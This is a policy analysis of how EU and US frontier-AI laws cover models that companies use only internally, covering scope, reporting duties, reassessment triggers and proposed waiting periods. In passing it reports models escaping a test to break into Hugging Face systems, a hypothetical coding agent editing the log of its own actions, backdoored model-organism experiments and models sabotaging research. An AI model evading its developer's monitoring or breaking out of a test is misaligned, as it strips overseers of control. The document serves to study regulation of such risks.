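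Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. Under them, AI research would count as scientific if a company did it on a small scale, under controlled conditions and without aiming to improve its products, their capabilities or how it trains them. Examples are *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs, and work on *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. In one model-organism experiment, researchers trained models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, then tested whether safety training removed it. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, as would developing new training methods that fix weaknesses in current models.

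The analogy gives a sensible answer in these cases, but Pistillo acknowledges that each criterion has problems. Some clearly scientific projects are enormous. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN had around 3,000 authors, and a future AI system might support science on a similar scale without any plan for a product. A tonne of chemicals also has no obvious equivalent in AI. Training compute is one candidate, but a small amount of computing can produce a dangerous result if the model has wide permissions.

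The purpose of research is hard to judge because it can change. Suppose a company's internal model produces a new machine learning method. The company may regard the method as general knowledge at first, then build its next commercial model on it a year later. Almost any research can count as science at the start if only its original purpose matters, but if later use matters, a company cannot know when it starts an experiment whether the Act applies.

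An analogy with EU data protection law would suit companies better. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and sets no limit on scale. Much of a frontier company's daily work would be scientific under that definition. REACH is the closer match in structure, because the AI Act also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, and a very broad definition of scientific research would leave that distinction with little meaning. But the AI Act does not refer to the definitions in REACH, and a court could ignore them.

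Under REACH, a chemicals company must notify the agency to get a temporary exemption from registration for product-oriented research. The AI Act does not require a company that relies on Article 2(6) to notify anyone. The company decides for itself that its model is scientific, and the AI Office may never learn of the decision.

### Three models put to the test

The following cases involve one imaginary company with headquarters in California and an office in Dublin. Engineers in Dublin use a coding agent, built on the company's best unreleased model, to write software that customers will run. Researchers use a second unreleased model, only in California, to generate training data and run experiments for its successor. A small team in Dublin trains a third model solely to study how a network stores information.

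| Test | Coding agent in Dublin | Research model in California | Small experimental model in Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| System put into service for own use in the Union (Arts 2(1)(a), 3(11)) | Yes | No | Yes, if the team builds a working system around it |
| Deployer in the Union (Art. 2(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Output used in the Union (Art. 2(1)(c), which applies to companies outside the EU) | Adds little, since the use is already in the Union | Only if the company sends results to Europe | Adds little, for the same reason |
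| General-purpose model placed on the market (Recital 97) | Probably, if the work is essential to the product | Probably not | No, because the model is not general enough |
| Exemption for scientific research (Art. 2(6)) | No | Probably not, because the research serves a product | Yes |
| Likely result | System covered, model probably covered | Model probably not covered | Not covered |

Whether the exclusion for internal processes covers the coding agent depends on whether the agent is "essential". The company can argue that it isn't, because Dublin's engineers managed without it two years ago. The opposing argument is that they now build the product with it and customers receive code it wrote. This argument seems stronger, particularly if the company has planned its staffing and release dates around the agent. If the same engineers used the same model only to summarise their meetings, the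 exclusion would probably apply. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends on the task, although the risk of a model acting against its operators' wishes depends more on its abilities and permissions.

The company could also easily avoid the question by withdrawing the agent from Dublin and keeping it in California. This would give the company a better argument that Article 55 does not apply to it, but European engineers would lose a useful tool and the model would be no safer.

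The research model is already in that position. The exemption for scientific research is unlikely to apply to it, because the whole purpose of the work is to produce a better commercial model. But the company hardly needs an exemption. It has not put the system into service "in the Union", so the rule in Recital 97 that would treat the model as placed on the market does not apply. If the researchers send their findings to colleagues in Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) may bring the system under the Act. That provision covers only systems, however, so on a strict reading the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks still do not apply.

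Once the company sells the successor in Europe, it would still be a considerable stretch to treat that whole new model as an "output" of the research model that Europeans use. The argument for doing so is that the research model produced training data and code that help to shape the successor, and Recital 12 includes content among outputs. The company will have duties for the successor in any case. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office a high-level description of how it plans to develop a model further over the next six months, including through the use of other AI models. The AI Office might therefore learn of an unreleased research model from a report about a different model, though it would not receive an evaluation of the research model.

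The answer for California changes if the research model is a variant, such as a helpful-only version, of one that the company already sells in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. The company would then have already placed that model on the Union market, and could no longer rely on its researchers' location. Many internal variants are developed this way. The geographical gap is widest for a new model that the company has not released in any form.

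A small model built for one experiment usually does not count as a general-purpose model, because it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. OpenAI, for instance, trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero, so that researchers could follow the computations more easily. Pistillo cites this as an example of scientific research. Even if such a model were general enough, Article 2(6) would exempt it for as long as the team used it only for science. Running the same experiment on the company's frontier model would not exempt that model, because the company did not build it specifically for research.

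### What lawyers and the Commission say

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the first version of Pistillo's analysis, called the literal reading on general-purpose models unpersuasive. In the May 2026 revision, Pistillo still calls the question open but reaches much the same conclusion, that the Act arguably covers most internal deployment, with narrow exceptions for purely scientific models and for work before deployment.

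In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI's report gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model that it had used only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from that finding to argue that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and she warns companies not to assume otherwise. Pistillo's conclusion is also about what the Act may cover, and neither author treats the Act's text as decisive.

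Other lawyers deny that the Act applied to the incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the issue in October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes its interviews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test.

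Scannell has a strong point on the wording, because Article 3(11) requires someone to supply a system for its intended purpose, and no company intends its model to escape. But this argument is about testing, and it does not show that the Act excludes an agent that a company deliberately gives to its European staff for months of ordinary work. Pistillo accepts that development before deployment is arguably outside the Act, so the two disagree less than they might appear to. Neither position resolves the harder question of when a company has stopped testing a model and started using it.

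Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports a more cautious view from Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing on the market and putting into service, and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Act's focus on products also explains why some of these powers are poorly suited to internal models. The AI Office can ask a company to recall or withdraw a model, or to limit its supply in the EU, but a company that has never supplied its model to anyone else has nothing to recall. Access for evaluation and orders to reduce risk would be more useful, if the AI Office has authority over the model at all.

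In one of its two statements on this question, the Commission told Soares in September 2026 that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's duties belong to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. If the company later releases a model in Europe, the duty can reach back to its training. Whether the company is also the provider of a model it never releases is the question in dispute. The Commission's statement doesn't settle this, although its wording seems to cover every internal model.

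In October an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, as Bot Mutiny reports: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then has an impact on the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. This policy is practical for a regulator that does not want to police every experiment, but it has little basis in the text. Article 2 contains no general test of impact on the market. The closest provision, on output "used in the Union", concerns systems and does not obviously include damage a system causes to somebody who never chose to use it.

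Neither statement deals directly with routine internal use, where no test is under way and nothing has escaped. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Such requests do not decide the scope of the Act, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are less able to rely on the uncertainty. Kwon and Casper think the Code determines whether a signatory's internal models are overseen or exempt. Pistillo points out that the Code's glossary defines use of a model to include the signatory's own use, and that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory may go ahead with developing or using a covered model only if it judges the systemic risks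 acceptable. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope, and a company could sign it and still maintain that a particular internal model is not covered.

Under the official's approach, the Act would not require a company to prevent an internal model from escaping, because it would begin to apply only when the model escaped and affected the European market. That conflicts with the purpose of Article 55, which is to make providers look for dangers and reduce them before they cause harm. Pistillo's reading avoids this problem for systems that staff in Europe already use, since the duties would start with that use. It helps much less with a new model that a company keeps in California, where any duty to check the model before using it would have to come from American law.

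## How American frontier AI laws treat internal use

The research model that the imaginary company keeps in California is largely outside the EU's rules, but Californian law can apply to it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that train very large models, even if nobody outside the company uses them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three exclude internal use from the definition of "deploy" and then set separate, lighter duties for it.

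### Which companies and which risks

Under SB 53, a company becomes a *frontier developer* when it starts training a general-purpose model that will take more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a helpful-only variant of a frontier model is also a frontier model. The definition applies whether or not the company sells the model, so SB 53 avoids the dispute over "placing on the market" that makes it unclear how the EU AI Act applies to internal models.

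The main internal-use duties, however, apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that raised several billion dollars, trained a frontier model and used it only to build a better one would not have to tell the state how it uses the model. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing before it has a superintelligence, could be in this position for years. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

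New York's lawmakers introduced this gap when they amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original act defined a large developer by its use of computing power, and the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

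The internal-use duties also concern only *catastrophic risk*. In all three states this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
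- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes risk from a developer's own "use" of a model, so it covers the loss of control that worries Stix and colleagues. It is poorly suited to their other concern, a gradual build-up of power in one company, because that might never involve a single incident. An in-house hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants is not a catastrophic risk, so other laws have to deal with it.

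### What counts as deploying a model

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model "available to a third party". The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. A company's own engineers are not a third party, so their use of a model is not deployment, however long it continues. Giving outside testers access does not count either, because the definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also excludes access that is mainly for research.

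The definition matters most for the public *transparency report*. A large developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report includes the model's intended uses, summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company never has to publish this report for a model that only its staff use. It can therefore report on the version that customers receive and publish nothing on a helpful-only version that its researchers run with fewer safeguards.

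SB 53 does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether the term covers another company in the same corporate group. If an AI laboratory gives an unreleased model to a sister company that runs a video platform, the sister company is a separate legal person and arguably a third party. The Act defines affiliates but uses the term only to add up revenue. A group that wants to avoid a transparency report therefore has a reason to keep the laboratory and the platform in one company.

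### Duties for a model that stays inside

A large developer in California must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics. One is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". For example, a coding agent with access to the company's servers might edit the program that records the agent's actions. Another is how the company protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of unreleased models from theft or tampering.

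The Act requires a company to describe its approach but sets no minimum standard for any of this. The legal force of the description depends on how specific it is. If a company promises in its framework that a named committee will approve every internal agent with access to training systems, the attorney general can sue when the committee is bypassed. If the company promises only "appropriate oversight", a breach is very hard to prove. New York requires slightly more, because a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.

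The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The default interval is three months, but a Californian developer may set another reasonable schedule by telling the Office in writing. New York and Illinois allow other schedules only if the regulator agrees.

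The word "any" weakens the provision, because it requires a summary only of assessments that exist and does not itself require the company to carry one out. That obligation comes indirectly from the framework, which must explain how the company assesses internal-use risk and which the company must follow. A company whose framework provides for one internal assessment a year might have nothing new to summarise in three quarters out of four. Kwon and Casper also point out that the regulator receives a summary, not the evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs, so it has to accept the company's description of its own models.

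According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments to the state's bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosing such information could threaten public safety. That concern is reasonable if an assessment describes how a model defeated the company's monitoring. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold entire assessments, since the Act already lets companies redact published documents to protect security and trade secrets.

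The same amendments cut California's maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York later cut its maximum penalties by the same proportion, Morrison Foerster reports, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of that size will not make a company give up a model that speeds up its research, although a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

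### When use becomes "extensive"

The framework covers how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the nearest the state laws come to requiring a check before internal deployment, but none of the three laws defines "extensively".

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, and 40 employees test it for dangerous abilities for the rest of the month. In April, eight researchers start running 2,000 copies of the model as agents, day and night, to carry out experiments for the next model. In June, the company makes the model the standard coding assistant for all 5,000 employees.

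If "extensively" refers to the number of people, the review is due before June, because only eight people were using the model in April. If it refers to the amount of work, the review is due before April, because 2,000 agents running round the clock work 48,000 hours a day, compared with 40,000 for 5,000 employees on eight-hour days. Kwon and Casper list other possible measures, including how long the use lasts, how closely the model is integrated with other systems and how far the company relies on its output. If reliance is the measure, the review would also be due before April if the design of the next model depends on the agents' experiments.

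April seems the better reading. The provision treats extensive internal use as an alternative to deployment, which suggests that lawmakers meant use with comparable risks. The Act also names the danger of a model getting round oversight, and agents that do AI research with little supervision are much closer to that danger than employees who ask for help with code. But the text does not rule out June, and the company, which writes the framework, could define extensive use as use by more than half its staff. The attorney general could then hold the company to that definition but would struggle to show that the definition itself was unlawful.

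Kwon and Casper suggest two kinds of test that could replace such a word. A functional test would depend on whether the model does consequential work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The April agents would probably meet it, but a regulator would need the company to admit what the agents were doing. A numerical test, such as a limit on the total computing power used to run the model, would be easier to verify and harder to evade. However, it would cover some harmless uses, and it would miss dangerous ones that use little computing power, such as a single agent with access to the training cluster.

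The missing definition of extensive use affects only the review, so it matters less than Kwon and Casper imply when they call extensive use the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The duties to manage internal-use risk and to send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. In April the company would therefore have to follow whatever its framework says about internal agents and include any assessment it made of them in its next summary. It could, however, wait until June to decide whether the model is safe enough to use so heavily.

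### Registration, and what Illinois adds

SB 53 has no register of developers, and a regulator that does not know a company should have sent a summary cannot notice that it is missing. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because a regulator needs facts about a company's models to establish that the law applies, but cannot demand those facts until it has done so.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paying a share of the office's costs. Because the rule covers developing and operating as well as deploying, it applies to a large developer that uses its model only in-house. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

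The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and three people the office can contact. It does not have to list models, so the office will know which companies to ask about internal use but not which models they are running. New York's Act also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It does not cover a model that stays in California, but it probably would if a single team used the model in Manhattan.

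Illinois copied the registration rule but requires annual renewal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, and calls Illinois's requirement for independent audits the most significant difference. The annual audits cover compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the parts on internal use, so an independent auditor will check whether a company follows its own rules for unreleased models.

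Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. The provision on internal-use summaries has no later start date, so it appears to apply from the beginning. During 2027, Illinois could therefore require summaries of internal assessments without requiring a framework that provides for such assessments. This will make little difference to companies that already have to publish a framework in California.

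### What the first year has shown

The public cannot see how many internal-use summaries companies sent to California in 2026 or what they contained. The summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the Office must report annually, in anonymised form, on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for disclosures by employees. Neither the Office nor the attorney general has to reveal whether any company filed an internal-use summary on time.

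Other parts of government may not see the summaries either. New York's office may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's rule on sharing mentions incident reports and employees' disclosures but not internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether the Office could forward a worrying one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim. Kwon and Casper, by contrast, find no independent means of verification in the Act. On internal use, the text of the Act supports Kwon and Casper. The Office must review incident reports, but the Act does not require it to review internal-use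 summaries and gives it no right to demand the data behind them.

Singer and colleagues want California to build on the law by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. The second recommendation is largely about internal use, since a company would automate its research with models it runs internally, possibly long before it sold them.

### Two federal definitions

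The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give a federal regulator much deeper access to models than any of the state laws provides. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The evaluations would test for scheming, loss of control and the potential to escape human oversight, all of which could arise during internal use.

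But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying with the programme, and Kwon and Casper point out that this ban can never affect a system that stays in the developer's custody. The duty to take part is broader and applies to anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes a company that uses its model to automate commercial research. Kwon and Casper conclude that such a company could break this duty undetected for years unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

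Stix and colleagues found earlier American bills that took the opposite approach and counted organisations that use AI internally as deployers. Under that definition, any duty on deployers applies to internal use without a separate list, so a company cannot avoid the stricter rules by keeping a model to itself. But a duty written for public release can make little sense inside a company. If running a model on staff computers counted as deployment, a company might have to publish a report before its engineers could try an unfinished version. The law would therefore need an exception for development, and companies would then argue, as they can under the EU AI Act, that ordinary internal use is still development.

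The state approach avoids this problem by giving internal use its own rules, but they are weaker than the rules for released models. For an internal model, a company must follow its own framework and send confidential summaries, but it doesn't have to publish what it found, as it would for a released model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duties for a purely internal model | What the regulator receives | What applies only on release |
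|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework that covers internal-use risk, with a review before extensive internal use | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Public transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, with more detail | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to; disclosure statement every two years | Public transparency report |
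| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to; disclosure statement every year | Public transparency report |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill, not enacted | Participation in a federal evaluation programme | Code, training data and weights, on request | Ban on deployment without compliance |

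In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill with the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice. They found some form of three weaknesses in all four frameworks: unclear scope, checks at fixed moments that miss continuous change, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. The state laws were the most explicit about internal use, while the federal bill offered the most detailed information to a regulator that already knew where to look. In the EU, a company must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

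### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. One proposal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Another, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the draft to early June 2026, the same week OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework.

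Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the federal government has already actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same model of published safety frameworks.

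The Congress elected in November 2026 may be more willing to regulate AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation in the new Congress. He notes that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto a bill, and he hopes this will lead to a modest law.

A modest federal law could leave internal models less regulated than they are now. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws and regulated only models that companies release, a company could use an unreleased model without publishing a framework for internal risk or sending any summary to a state regulator. A federal law with its own internal-use duties could instead extend them to developers with little revenue, which all three states now leave out.

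## When checks fall due if nothing is released

A public release gives regulators a date by which the company must finish its tests and write its report, and anyone who reads the announcement knows when to ask for them. A model that stays inside the company may never reach such a date, because staff can come to rely on it gradually. Pistillo gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which staff took up while it was still in training. It would be hard to name the day on which it changed from an experiment to an everyday tool.

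Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws handle internal models badly because they rely on static compliance criteria, which assume that a product stays much the same between checks. An internal model can pass its first assessment and then train on the company's own code, which makes it much better at navigating the company's systems. Engineers may connect it to other models, and the group may behave in ways that no single model did in testing. Different teams may also adapt their own copies, which then keep changing separately. Within two months, the original test result may not describe any version in use.

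If a model has no release date, a law can require a new check when the model changes or after a set period. The EU's Code of Practice relies mainly on changes, while the American state laws rely more on set periods.

### Triggers in the Code of Practice

Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. Most of this work consists of "lighter-touch" evaluations, which companies can automate. Each company chooses the trigger points for these evaluations, such as when a model has completed a certain amount of training, when more staff get access to it, or when it gains new tools or permissions.

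A full assessment requires the company to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and start again. The Code requires a full assessment at least before the company places the model on the market. If giving staff a system built on the model counts as placing it on the market, the assessment is due before they start using it. If not, the company may have to do only the lighter checks for as long as the model stays inside the company. It must look further if those checks or a serious incident give it reason to, but the company itself judges whether they do.

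The *Model Report*, which sets out the test results and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, is also due when the model is placed on the market. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. Kwon and Casper mention two of the Code's examples: access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it runs). Measure 7.6 also requires an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models on the market. In both cases the company must also carry out a new full assessment, though it need not repeat parts of the last one that are still appropriate. But a company that has never written a Model Report has nothing to update, so Measure 7.6 mainly affects models that are already on the market.

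Even the annual review of the safety framework depends on a release, because a signatory must complete it every 12 months counting from the day it places the model on the market. A company that never does so has no annual review due, but it must still review the framework if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works, for example after a near miss.

One deadline does not depend on release. The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The framework must describe and justify the trigger points, and the AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days. Kwon and Casper are right that the company applies the triggers itself, but in the EU the AI Office can see them and object before anything goes wrong if, for example, they leave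 out new permissions.

### Criteria and calendars in the state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also let the company decide which changes require disclosure. A large developer must explain in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily through February, connects it to new tools and changes how staff use it. By March the model's abilities may be very different, but the company does not have to disclose anything if each change counts as minor under its own criteria.

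Stricter criteria for substantial modification would help less than this example suggests, because the main disclosure that follows one is the public transparency report. A developer could admit that it has transformed a purely internal model and still not have to publish a report.

Without a release, the remaining checks depend on the calendar. The developer must send the state its summary every three months and review its framework once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days. The annual review covers the company's procedures, not any particular model, so the summary is the only regular report on what has happened to an internal model. Three months is a long interval for a system that engineers change every day. But with a fixed interval, unlike a trigger based on change, the regulator knows when to expect a report without first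 having to learn that the model has changed.

### Why it matters who makes the change

The EU has another rule for large modifications, but it applies to companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is indicative.

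Suppose a developer trains a model with systemic risk using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. If a customer spends 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations retraining it, the customer becomes a provider and must assess the new model before placing it on the market. If the original developer does the same retraining, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage in the life of the same model, so there is no new provider, placing on the market or date for a full assessment.

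The distinction is reasonable when there are two companies, because the original developer cannot answer for what a customer later does to the model. When one company fills every role, there is no outsider whose work could cross the threshold, and retraining its own model, however extensive, does not by itself require a new full assessment. Under Measure 7.6, the company must carry one out if it judges that its earlier reasons no longer hold. If the model is among its most capable on the market, it must also do so when a six-monthly update falls due. A model that it has never released has no six-monthly date.

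### Ten small changes

A company can also miss a large change by looking at each small one separately. Suppose it tests its internal coding agent for skill at breaking into computer systems, and its rules require a reassessment whenever a single change raises the score by at least 10%. Engineers update the agent once a week for ten weeks, and each update raises the score by 3%. No single update triggers a reassessment, but the gains compound, so the agent ends up scoring about 34% higher than the version the company assessed.

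A *cumulative trigger* would compare each new version with the last fully assessed version. After three updates the agent is 9.3% above that baseline, and the fourth takes it to 12.6%, so the company must reassess it in the fourth week. That version becomes the new baseline, and the eighth update triggers another reassessment. The company would assess the agent twice in ten weeks instead of not at all. If it had to complete each reassessment before staff used the new version, staff would never use a version that scored more than 9.3% above the last assessed one.

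As worded, Measure 7.6 arguably already requires something similar. The company must check whether the reasons in its last report still hold, which means comparing the current model with the assessed one, not with last week's version. A company that judged every update in isolation would be applying the measure wrongly. Kwon and Casper worry that it could do so without anyone outside noticing. A numerical cumulative trigger would make the error easier to prove, if the company kept its test results.

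The trigger would still miss some changes. A 3% gain may be smaller than the random variation between two runs of the same test, so the company would have to test the current version against the baseline instead of adding up weekly gains. If engineers gave the agent permission to start training runs, it could do far more damage without any improvement in its score. Two teams could also each make three updates to their own copy, leaving the company with two untested variants just below the trigger.

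Kwon and Casper suggest adding triggers for new high-stakes uses, patterns of worrying incidents, and particular abilities such as sophisticated deception. They warn that a company might train its models to pass the relevant tests. They also consider continuous oversight, in which a company records every modification and regulators inspect the records periodically. This would avoid the need to define a material change in advance, but regulators would need staff who could understand the records.

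### A minimum wait before internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for testing models for dangerous abilities earlier in development instead of mainly before release. In 2026 several authors proposed a more specific rule requiring a company to wait a minimum period before using a new model internally. This would set a due date for checks that does not depend on a release.

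*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed version. A developer would regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at one stage of training, and send an auditor its *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works, but the auditor can use it later to confirm that the model in use is the one the developer filed.

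The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when one agent works on a long task. The proposal would let the developer continue training during the wait, because a ban would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

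The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, so gains would add up across updates. If "substantially" meant 10%, the coding agent in the earlier example would come under the rule at the fourth update, even though no single update was large. The developer would initially decide whether the rule applied, but would face a penalty if that decision turned out to be wrong.

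Other versions restrict only the use of new models for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let companies use a model for that purpose only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The group wants to slow the development of more capable AI and delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes a speed limit among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic has committed to try 14 days. Under these versions, a company could give a new model to its legal department at once but would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

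### How much a wait would cost, and whether it would work

The delay to research seems fairly small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. They attribute this to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

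Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. Still, they make it harder to argue that a wait would cripple research. They instead support the objection from Lifland, and from Gould and Bostock, that waits this short would add little time to solve safety problems.

A wait could be worthwhile for testing even if it barely slowed progress, but ten days is probably too short for that. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, while a 60-day wait would leave enough time for outsiders to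 test the model and for the company to respond.

A fixed waiting period also ends regardless of what the tests find. Amodei addresses this with a separate proposal, under which companies would complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model. The government would be able to block either step if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

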